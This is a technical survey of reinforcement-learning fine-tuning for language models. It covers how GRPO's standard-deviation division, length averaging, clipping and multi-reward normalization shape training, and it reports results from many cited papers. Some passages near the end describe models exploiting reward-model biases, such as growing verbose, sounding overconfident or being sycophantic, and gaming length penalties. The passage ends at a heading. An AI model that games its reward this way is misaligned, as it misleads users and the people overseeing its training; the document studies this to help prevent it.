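Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. If four are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

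| Correct answers in the group | Advantages without the division (correct, wrong) | Advantages with the division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 |

The division doubles the advantages in the evenly split group and roughly triples them in the other two. The effect is stronger in larger groups. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when only one answer is correct, dropping the division can shrink the advantages up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

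Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the whole group's update. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and each correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$. Adding up the $k$ correct answers and dividing by $G$ gives $\sigma$ times their average log-probability gradient, $\bar s_+$. The wrong answers contribute $-\sigma$ times theirs, $\bar s_-$, so the update is

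$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. It falls from 0.331 to 0.109 for the group with one correct answer, and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the evenly split group.

### The arcsine objective

Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, which is also its average reward there. Without the division, the expected update follows $\nabla p$, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. In a very large group, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The program treats this as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the division turns the expected update into

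$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right)$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The division therefore changes the quantity that the averaged updates increase, from the average of $p$ over prompts to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes GRPO this way, as an ordinary policy gradient applied to a transformed reward.

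An update can improve one objective and worsen the other. Suppose it raises the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 60% and lowers it on another from 10% to 1%. The average success rate rises by half a percentage point. But the first change adds 0.20 to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ and the second subtracts 0.44, so the arcsine objective falls.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several other training rules also increase some function of the success rate. The table gives the weight that each rule puts on a small gain in $p$ when groups are large. The last rule, from Thrampoulidis and colleagues, multiplies GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate.

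| Rule | Effective objective | Weight at 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divide by the variance instead | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Average the gradients of correct answers only | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO times the failure rate | $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 |

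Small groups weaken the effect of the division. In groups of two or three, every group with both correct and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so the division only changes the step size and the objective is still the average of $p$. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for the objective at every group size, and the formula approaches the arcsine as groups grow. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves the objective closer to $p$.

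Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate. They point out that a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt maximizes both objectives, and they compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task. Their argument assumes that the model has enough capacity and trains for long enough. When many prompts remain unsolved, dividing by the standard deviation still affects which prompts improve at the expense of others.

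### Relative weight and total push

GRPO gives a prompt of medium difficulty a larger total push (a factor of 0.5) than a hard prompt with only one correct answer (0.331), even though that lone answer gets an advantage of 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap between the two prompts but doesn't close it.

In a toy policy with one adjustable score $z$ per prompt, the success rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. For very large groups, the expected push on the score is therefore $p(1-p)$ without dividing by the standard deviation and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it.

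| Success rate | Without the division | With the division, very large groups | With the division, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.218 | 0.117 |
| Ratio | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation reduces the medium prompt's lead from 5.3 times to 3.9 times. The reduction would be greater in very large groups, but at a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that the 5% prompt needs groups of 69 answers to get 95% of the push it would get in very large groups, while the 50% prompt needs 11.

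They also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% get 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it. The share going to prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

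In that simulation, Bay and Yearick trained 6,000 toy prompts, each with its own score, for 150 steps. The quarter of prompts that started hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of this gap may come from step size, because dividing by a number no greater than 0.5 at least doubles every update unless the learning rate is lowered to match. The prompts also shared no weights, so progress on one could not affect another.

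### Small groups and discarded groups

A separate bias comes from estimating the baseline with a few answers and then looking only at groups that produce an update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes groups that contain at least one correct and one wrong answer. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, every such group of eight has a mean of at least 12.5%, and these means average 14.9%. The baseline is therefore too high, and the advantages before any division are too low by about 0.099 on average. At a 95% success rate, the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high by the same amount.

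Yang and colleagues prove in general that advantages are, on average, too low when the success rate is below 50% and too high when it is above 50%. If the success rate is below $1/G$, the advantages are too low in every mixed group.

Yang and colleagues note, however, that subtracting the group mean is unbiased when all groups are included, as they are in ordinary training. On the 95% prompt, for example, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.05. Its average advantage in mixed groups of eight is 0.145, but about 70% of the time the other seven answers are also correct and its advantage is zero. The average over both cases is 0.044, or seven eighths of 0.05. A correct answer on the 5% prompt also gets seven eighths of its proper advantage, so this shortfall does not favor either prompt.

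The effect of discarding groups depends on what replaces them. If the program replaces them with groups for other randomly chosen prompts, the expected update grows but keeps its direction. If it resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the 5% prompt's influence roughly triples, while the 50% prompt's hardly changes.

Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix the estimates, because the standard deviation is computed from the same few answers. In a very large group, a correct answer on the 5% prompt would get a normalized advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight it can get no more than 2.65. Yang and colleagues propose tracking the model's success rate across batches and using it to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less. They report improvements on five mathematics benchmarks, but the reweighting also changes the effective objective, so the improvements may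 not come from correcting the bias.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

The usual argument for subtracting the group mean assumes that an answer does not affect the rewards of the others in its group. Rewards for diversity violate this assumption. An answer that differs from the rest raises their diversity rewards as well as its own, and so raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward.

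In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze training when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Their theorem covers any reward that treats those other answers symmetrically, and their main version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. To increase the average reward of a group of $G$ answers, the update should count each answer's effect on its own reward plus its full effect on the total reward of the others. GRPO counts the effect on the answer's own reward but subtracts $1/(G-1)$ times its effect on the others' total. It therefore favors answers that lower the others' rewards, as in a zero-sum tournament.

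This matters a great deal when, for example, an answer earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group. An unusual answer raises its own bonus and the others' combined bonus by equal amounts. The correct update counts both, for a total weight of 2, but GRPO gives a weight of only $1-1/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. It therefore keeps none of the intended bonus in groups of two, a third in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size.

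Suppose a group has two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples when they differ. Two different answers get a reward of 2.4 each, and two identical ones get 0.8 each. Subtracting the group's mean gives advantages of zero in both cases, so GRPO does not reinforce the different answers.

Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the final probabilities of answers after training in a simple case. Suppose there are four possible answers with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it. The formula gives the following probabilities.

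| Update rule | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline independent of the group | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct gradient of the group's average reward | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |

They tested these predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, by having it answer four-option prompts with a single letter. After 500 steps, all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula ended close to the predicted probabilities, with differences that added up to at most 0.018 over the four options. Tripling the bonus in groups of four brought GRPO to the correct solution, but no bonus is large enough in groups of two.

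A larger experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers for many countries. The model was prompted to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The reward was twice the survey share of the chosen answer, minus the fraction of the group's other answers that matched it. Maximizing the group's average reward would make the model's answers match the survey distribution.

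Gao and colleagues measured error by adding up the squared differences between the model's answer probabilities and the survey shares. If people split 60% to 40%, a model that always gives the majority answer has an error of 0.32, and one that matches the split has an error of zero. A low error shows that the model can reproduce a population's spread of answers when told to speak as one of its members, but not what views it would express without that instruction.

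| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Corrected update | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

The untrained model's error was 0.197, so GRPO with groups of two made the match much worse. After that training, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer on 97% of the test items. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help GRPO, whose error was then 0.508 with groups of two and 0.207 with groups of four. The corrected update, which the paper calls Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's average reward.

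In a test on open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues trained with groups of two and a reward that multiplied quality by a diversity factor to encourage variety. Among ten answers to the same prompt, the average number of distinct ones was 4.33 before training, 2.65 after GRPO and 4.56 after the corrected update. But the first answer's average quality score was higher after GRPO (9.04) than after the corrected update (8.51), so a user who reads only one answer might prefer the GRPO model.

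These are some of the clearest cases of an algorithm overriding a reward. The survey experiment used the same reward for both updates, and the theory had predicted which update would collapse onto the majority answer. Someone who read only the reward code would see a penalty for repeating answers and expect varied ones.

### Sums of several rewards

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format, and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that the division can then erase how far apart the totals are. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn one point for each of two criteria. If one earns 0 and the other 1, their normalized advantages are −1 and 1. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better answer now satisfies both criteria.

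Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. Liu and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately, add the results, and then rescale the sums across the whole batch. Before this rescaling, the advantages in the second case are twice those in the first.

A related problem arises when the rewards vary by different amounts. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, notes that the reward with the highest variance can dominate the advantage. Suppose two of four answers get 3 for correctness and the other two get −3, and one answer in each pair gets an extra point for format. After GRPO normalizes the totals, being correct adds 1.97 to an answer's advantage and having the right format adds only 0.33. Normalizing the two rewards separately makes each add 2. But the designer may have chosen the different scales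 deliberately, and would then have to restore the difference with explicit weights.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged their results over five runs.

| Training | Tool-use accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
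| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalization (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division left accuracy almost unchanged, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A difference in scale between groups may also have contributed. If four answers are equally correct and half have the right format, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±0.5 without it. If half of them earn 3 for correctness, half earn −3 and all have the same format, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it. Without the division, the difference in correctness therefore produces advantages six times as large as the difference in format does.

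In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, accuracy was 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with separate normalization, both below the starting model's 55.4%. They then gave the length point to short answers only if they were correct. Accuracy rose to 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with separate normalization. Changing the reward added 3.1 or 4.6 points and separate normalization added 2.9 or 4.4, so the two mattered about equally. Part of the gain came from allowing longer answers. With GRPO, for example, the share of answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

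Reducing the weight on the length reward had little effect until the weight was down to a quarter. For GRPO, this is partly because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are wrong and only their length rewards differ, halving the length reward also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. But separate normalization, which applies the weights after dividing, was also insensitive to moderate changes, so there must be another reason. Liu and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to the length limit being much easier to learn than the mathematics.

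### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. Gradient methods need shorter steps where the objective curves sharply, because the gradient changes quickly there. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. This limit is highest at a success rate of 50%, where the division enlarges the gradient least.

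One convergence proof gives a better guarantee with the division than without it whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. It assumes that each prompt has a single correct answer and that updates for one prompt do not affect the others. Measured gradients for different prompts were nearly independent at the start of training but became more correlated later. A better guarantee also does not prove that training is faster, so the case for the division depends on experiments.

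Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with three random seeds per method. In one comparison, they divided every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which changes the overall scale but not the relative weights of prompts in the batch. The first two columns are for models trained on easy and hard subsets of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

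| Division | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each group's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| By the batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave the best result in every column, so scale alone does not explain the gain. On the hard subset, it scored about seven points higher than no division after 300 steps and three points higher after 500. The other methods were catching up, which suggests that at least part of the benefit was faster learning rather than a better final policy.

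The benefit disappeared in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Its final accuracy on those problems was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it. Few prompts still produced mixed groups, and those that did had similar success rates. In groups of eight, the division can make one mixed group count at most about 1.5 times as much as another, which also limited its effect. In a single run on harder problems, the model scored about six points higher on a held-out test with the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found little difference between normalization choices after training a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps.

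Ge and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. Prompts with a small standard deviation get larger updates but are sampled less often. In theory, these effects cancel, and the expected update again follows the average success rate. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached 87.1%, slightly better than ordinary GRPO with or without the division. A developer can therefore keep the adaptive step size without adopting the arcsine objective.

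One can also defend the division as a kind of curriculum, because it gives hard prompts extra weight. This fits Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which the hardest prompts improved more with the division. But the division gives the same extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves, which a curriculum would normally drop. Multiplying the advantages by the failure rate reduces the weight of those easy prompts while keeping most of the extra weight on hard ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret this change as regularization, because the term it adds to the objective rewards the policy for keeping some probability on wrong answers and so continuing to explore.

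Dividing by the standard deviation may speed up learning but also worsen calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often events occur. Ge and colleagues cite a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that, when models predict uncertain outcomes, removing the division can improve calibration but slows training. A developer who compared only accuracy would miss the change in calibration.

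## Averaging over answer length

GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so it divides each token's advantage by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer only a tenth as strongly per token. If both answers are correct and have an advantage of 1, training reinforces the short one ten times as strongly per token.

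*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that a longer answer also has more tokens, so the two totals are equal. They are, but under the policy gradient they should be unequal, because it uses the answer's log probability, which is an undivided sum over tokens. Dividing that sum by the answer's length has the same effect as dividing the advantage by the length. The two wrong answers then count as if they had earned −0.01 and −0.001, so a policy that can't solve a problem scores better by this measure if its wrong answers are longer.

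### Three ways to average

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. The table gives the weight on each token in a group of four answers with advantages of 1 and −1. It omits a factor of one quarter that all three rules share.

| Rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
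|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer (GRPO) | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Average over all tokens in the group (DAPO) | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.0018 |
| Constant divisor of 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Dividing by a constant only changes the step size, so it adds no length bias. All-token averaging gives every token in a group the same weight, but that weight is larger for prompts with short answers. Each token would get 0.01 if all four answers had 100 tokens, and 0.001 if all four had 1,000. An answer's own length also changes the weight slightly, because its tokens count toward the total. In a group of 16 whose other answers add up to 7,500 tokens, the penalty per token for a 1,000-token failure is 89% of the penalty for a 100-token one, compared with 10% under GRPO.

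GRPO's rule favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, so its overall effect on length depends on how often the model succeeds. Take a toy policy that has a separate score for each of the four answers in the table, and whose short and long answers are equally likely to be correct. With large groups, GRPO makes short answers more common if the success rate is above 50% and long answers more common if it is below. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, but they consider the effect on GRPO minor because the contributions of correct and wrong answers to each update roughly balance.

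*DAPO* (2025) recommends averaging over all tokens because, under GRPO's rule, a model learns too little from good long solutions and is barely penalized for the gibberish and repetition common in very long answers. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO's rule increased answer length and entropy in a way the developers considered unhealthy. Switching to the all-token average raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition only from 41% to 42%, but they found that it made training more stable.

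Some practitioners recommend the opposite change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that all-token averaging lets long answers dominate the loss and rewards length. *EviRover* (2026) points out that it upsets the balance between positive and negative advantages. For example, if correct answers average 100 tokens and wrong ones 1,000, a group with equal numbers of each puts ten times as much total weight on the wrong ones. But the plain policy gradient has the same imbalance, and it does not favor longer or shorter answers when their rewards are equal. Long successes and long failures both get more total weight. The practical concern is noise, since a few very long answers can dominate an update.

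### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the length division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward leveled off. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter after Dr. GRPO than after GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. A comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar difference in length.

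The length argument predicts this pattern, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from length averaging.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. In response, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of the model it started from. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206, both increases of about eightfold. A bias toward long failures should have lengthened wrong answers more than correct ones, so it is unlikely to explain most of this growth. The comparison is rough because it leaves out answers that hit the length limit, and because a habit of writing at length on hard questions could spread to easy ones.

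Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's objective sums over tokens without this division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text has the same length. Longer answers in a PPO run may therefore have the same cause as in GRPO.

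### Comparisons from 2026

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared averaging rules in *Balanced Aggregation*, keeping the advantages, clipping and sampling the same. They trained two Qwen models for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They also tested their own rule, which averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers and weights each average by its number of answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, at its peak during training and at the end.

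| Model and training problems | Within each answer | Over all tokens | Separately for correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

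Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that all-token averaging suits the 7-billion-parameter model and per-answer averaging suits the smaller one. They argue that the larger model's answers vary more in length, so underweighting long ones does more harm, while the smaller model's correct and wrong answers differ more in length. The results only partly support their conclusion. All-token averaging had the higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, but per-answer averaging had the higher final accuracy in three of the four. Many of the differences are around one percentage point, so they could be due to chance.

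Liu, Yin and colleagues found a much larger effect on length. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, which computes one probability ratio per answer and clips whole answers. The model, data and reward were the same, but answers became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Their explanation is that GSPO's clipping removed more wrong answers than correct ones from the updates, so correct answers dominated, and dividing by length favors short answers among the correct ones.

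They corrected this by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. On a validation set, average length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 11.8% to 14.7% for the smaller model and from 76.7% to 83.6% for the larger. Cancelling the division made answers longer here, whereas they became shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results fit the mechanism, because the division favors short answers when successes dominate the updates and long ones when failures do.

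Two smaller findings also suggest that wrong answers are the source of the extra length. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 grade-school problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

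### Discounted credit in PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives a different argument for PPO, based on the sign of the reward and on how PPO spreads credit over tokens. A token gets credit when the value model's prediction rises after it or when the actual reward exceeds the prediction. Earlier tokens also get this credit, multiplied by a setting called $\lambda$ for each step back. With the common value of 0.95, the last token of an answer gets full credit for the difference between the reward and the prediction, the token ten places earlier gets about 60% of that credit, and the token a hundred places earlier gets about 0.6%. With $\lambda=1$, every token gets full credit.

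Suppose the final reward is 1 lower than predicted and the earlier predictions hardly change. With $\lambda=0.95$, the token credits add up to about −20 in any long answer. The average per token is −0.20 for a 100-token answer and −0.02 for a 1,000-token one, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. When the final reward is higher than predicted, the shorter answer has the lower loss. The paper concludes that PPO lengthens answers when most rewards are negative and shortens them when most are positive.

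A smaller loss on a longer answer does not prove that training will lengthen answers, because the program treats the sampled answers as fixed when it computes the gradient. A toy policy provides a more direct test. Suppose one adjustable score controls the policy's chance of stopping after each token, which starts at 1%. Every answer earns −1, and an untrained value model always predicts zero. With $\lambda=0.95$ and no division by length, the average gradient for the score is −0.83 per answer, so the policy learns to stop later. This happens because the final decision to stop receives the full penalty, while most of the earlier decisions to continue receive almost none. With $\lambda=1$, the penalties for stopping and continuing cancel exactly, and the average gradient is zero. Dividing by length makes it −0.037 even with $\lambda=1$. If every answer earns 1 instead, all the signs reverse.

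The paper's conclusion therefore holds in this toy policy, but only while the value model is wrong. Once the value model has learned to predict −1 everywhere, the final reward matches its prediction, so there is no pressure on length. Setting $\lambda=1$ also removes the pressure from discounting, but according to the paper, the value model's errors then add up over the answer and can make training slow or unstable.

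To test the argument, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it always failed. Every answer earned −0.5, so the reward didn't favor any length. With PPO, answers grew longer as the loss fell. The falling loss is weak evidence, because dividing by a greater length lowers it automatically, but the growth in length is hard to attribute to the reward or to better reasoning. With GRPO, training on four unsolvable problems made answers shorter, and they soon fell below 80 tokens. GRPO's advantages are zero when all rewards are identical, so only the KL penalty was left to affect training. The researchers suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty.

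They also trained the model with PPO on eight MATH problems, as a second phase meant to shorten its answers. Average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from a general science test. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so the shorter reasoning may have made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

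### Why DPO can lengthen answers

DPO sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens without dividing by length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* shows that every token in an answer gets the same coefficient in the gradient. Small changes therefore add up over a long answer. With $\beta=0.1$, raising each token's log probability by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the implicit reward of a 100-token answer and 1 to that of a 1,000-token answer. If people tended to prefer the longer answer in the training pairs, DPO can fit many of their choices at once by making the patterns typical of long answers slightly more likely.

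This tendency toward long answers has to come from the comparisons. If people preferred shorter answers, the same sum would push just as hard against long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that policies are wordy after both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, which suggests that human preferences are a common cause.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that summing log-probabilities without dividing by length could favor short answers, because longer texts have lower probabilities. DPO largely avoids this problem by comparing each answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. The two models are the same at the start of training, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero regardless of its length. The guide also describes a version of DPO that divides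 by length, as SimPO does, and reports that this version reduces gaming of length but can make a model worse at following instructions.

### Telling the causes apart

Answers can become longer because of the algorithm, because the reward favors length, or because the task needs more reasoning. A mechanical check that ignores length doesn't reward it directly, but longer answers may still earn more reward if they are correct more often. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO shortened answers when they trained on a mixed collection of science and reasoning questions, but lengthened them when they added a set of harder mathematics problems.

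Changing only the divisor measures the algorithm's share of the extra length. Changing only the reward, for example by removing the part that depends on length, measures the reward's share, and changing only the prompts measures the task's share. Testing every combination of these changes would also show whether the causes interact, as they appear to in the GSPO results.

Each combination of algorithm and reward needs several runs. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained the same model with GRPO using different data seeds, and average answer length ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. A comparison of two algorithms with one run each could easily show a threefold difference in length by chance.

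The experimenter should also compare the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same question, because wrong answers come disproportionately from hard questions, which need longer reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones. If wrong answers grow longer relative to correct ones on the same question, and switching to a constant divisor stops this, the length division is the likely cause.

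Finding out whether the extra length is useful requires a separate test, such as limiting the number of tokens and measuring how much accuracy falls. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that in some unstable runs, models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In the second-phase experiment with PPO, responses could be less than half as long with little loss of accuracy.

### Length penalties and other biases

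If the preference for long answers comes from the reward model, changing the divisor doesn't remove it. A developer may instead subtract a length penalty from the reward, but Lamparth and colleagues show that this can make other biases worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general user requests, using a public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from each answer's reward, with four random seeds for each setting.

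The penalties shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model can overrate several features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. When a penalty cancels the gain from one of them, training can still raise the reward through the others. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room for caveats and for working through a question, which would make them sound more confident and contain more errors even if the reward model did not favor confidence. One could test this by prompting the model trained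 without a penalty to give equally short answers and measuring how confident they sound. The paper's definition covers both explanations, because it requires only that another bias changes and true quality does not improve.

Developers usually check a correction like this by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality, because the fixed answers don't show what a policy will write after training on the new reward. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend optimizing policies against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

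Changing the divisor does not alter how the reward model ranks answers, so it adds no reward for confidence. It could still change confidence indirectly by making answers shorter. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on reward, length and accuracy, but these measures would not show a change in confidence.

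## Clipping and the experiments with random rewards

Dividing by answer length changes how much a token counts in an update. Clipping can stop a token from counting at all, and whether it does depends largely on how likely the token was when the policy sampled it.

### How the two limits work

With a limit of 20%, clipping removes a token's gradient only if the ratio of the token's current probability to its old probability is outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 and the gradient would move the ratio further outside it.

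| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes the token up | Pushes the token up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Pushes the token down | Pushes the token down |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its upward gradient once its probability rises above 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The upper limit therefore never affects tokens that start above about 0.83.

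Any token's probability can fall to the lower limit, but a common token's score has to fall much more to get it there. In a softmax policy, lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.008 takes a drop of only about 0.23 in its score, whereas lowering it from 0.9 to 0.72 takes a drop of 1.25. Clipping therefore acts mostly on tokens that were already unlikely.

### Why random rewards cancel without clipping

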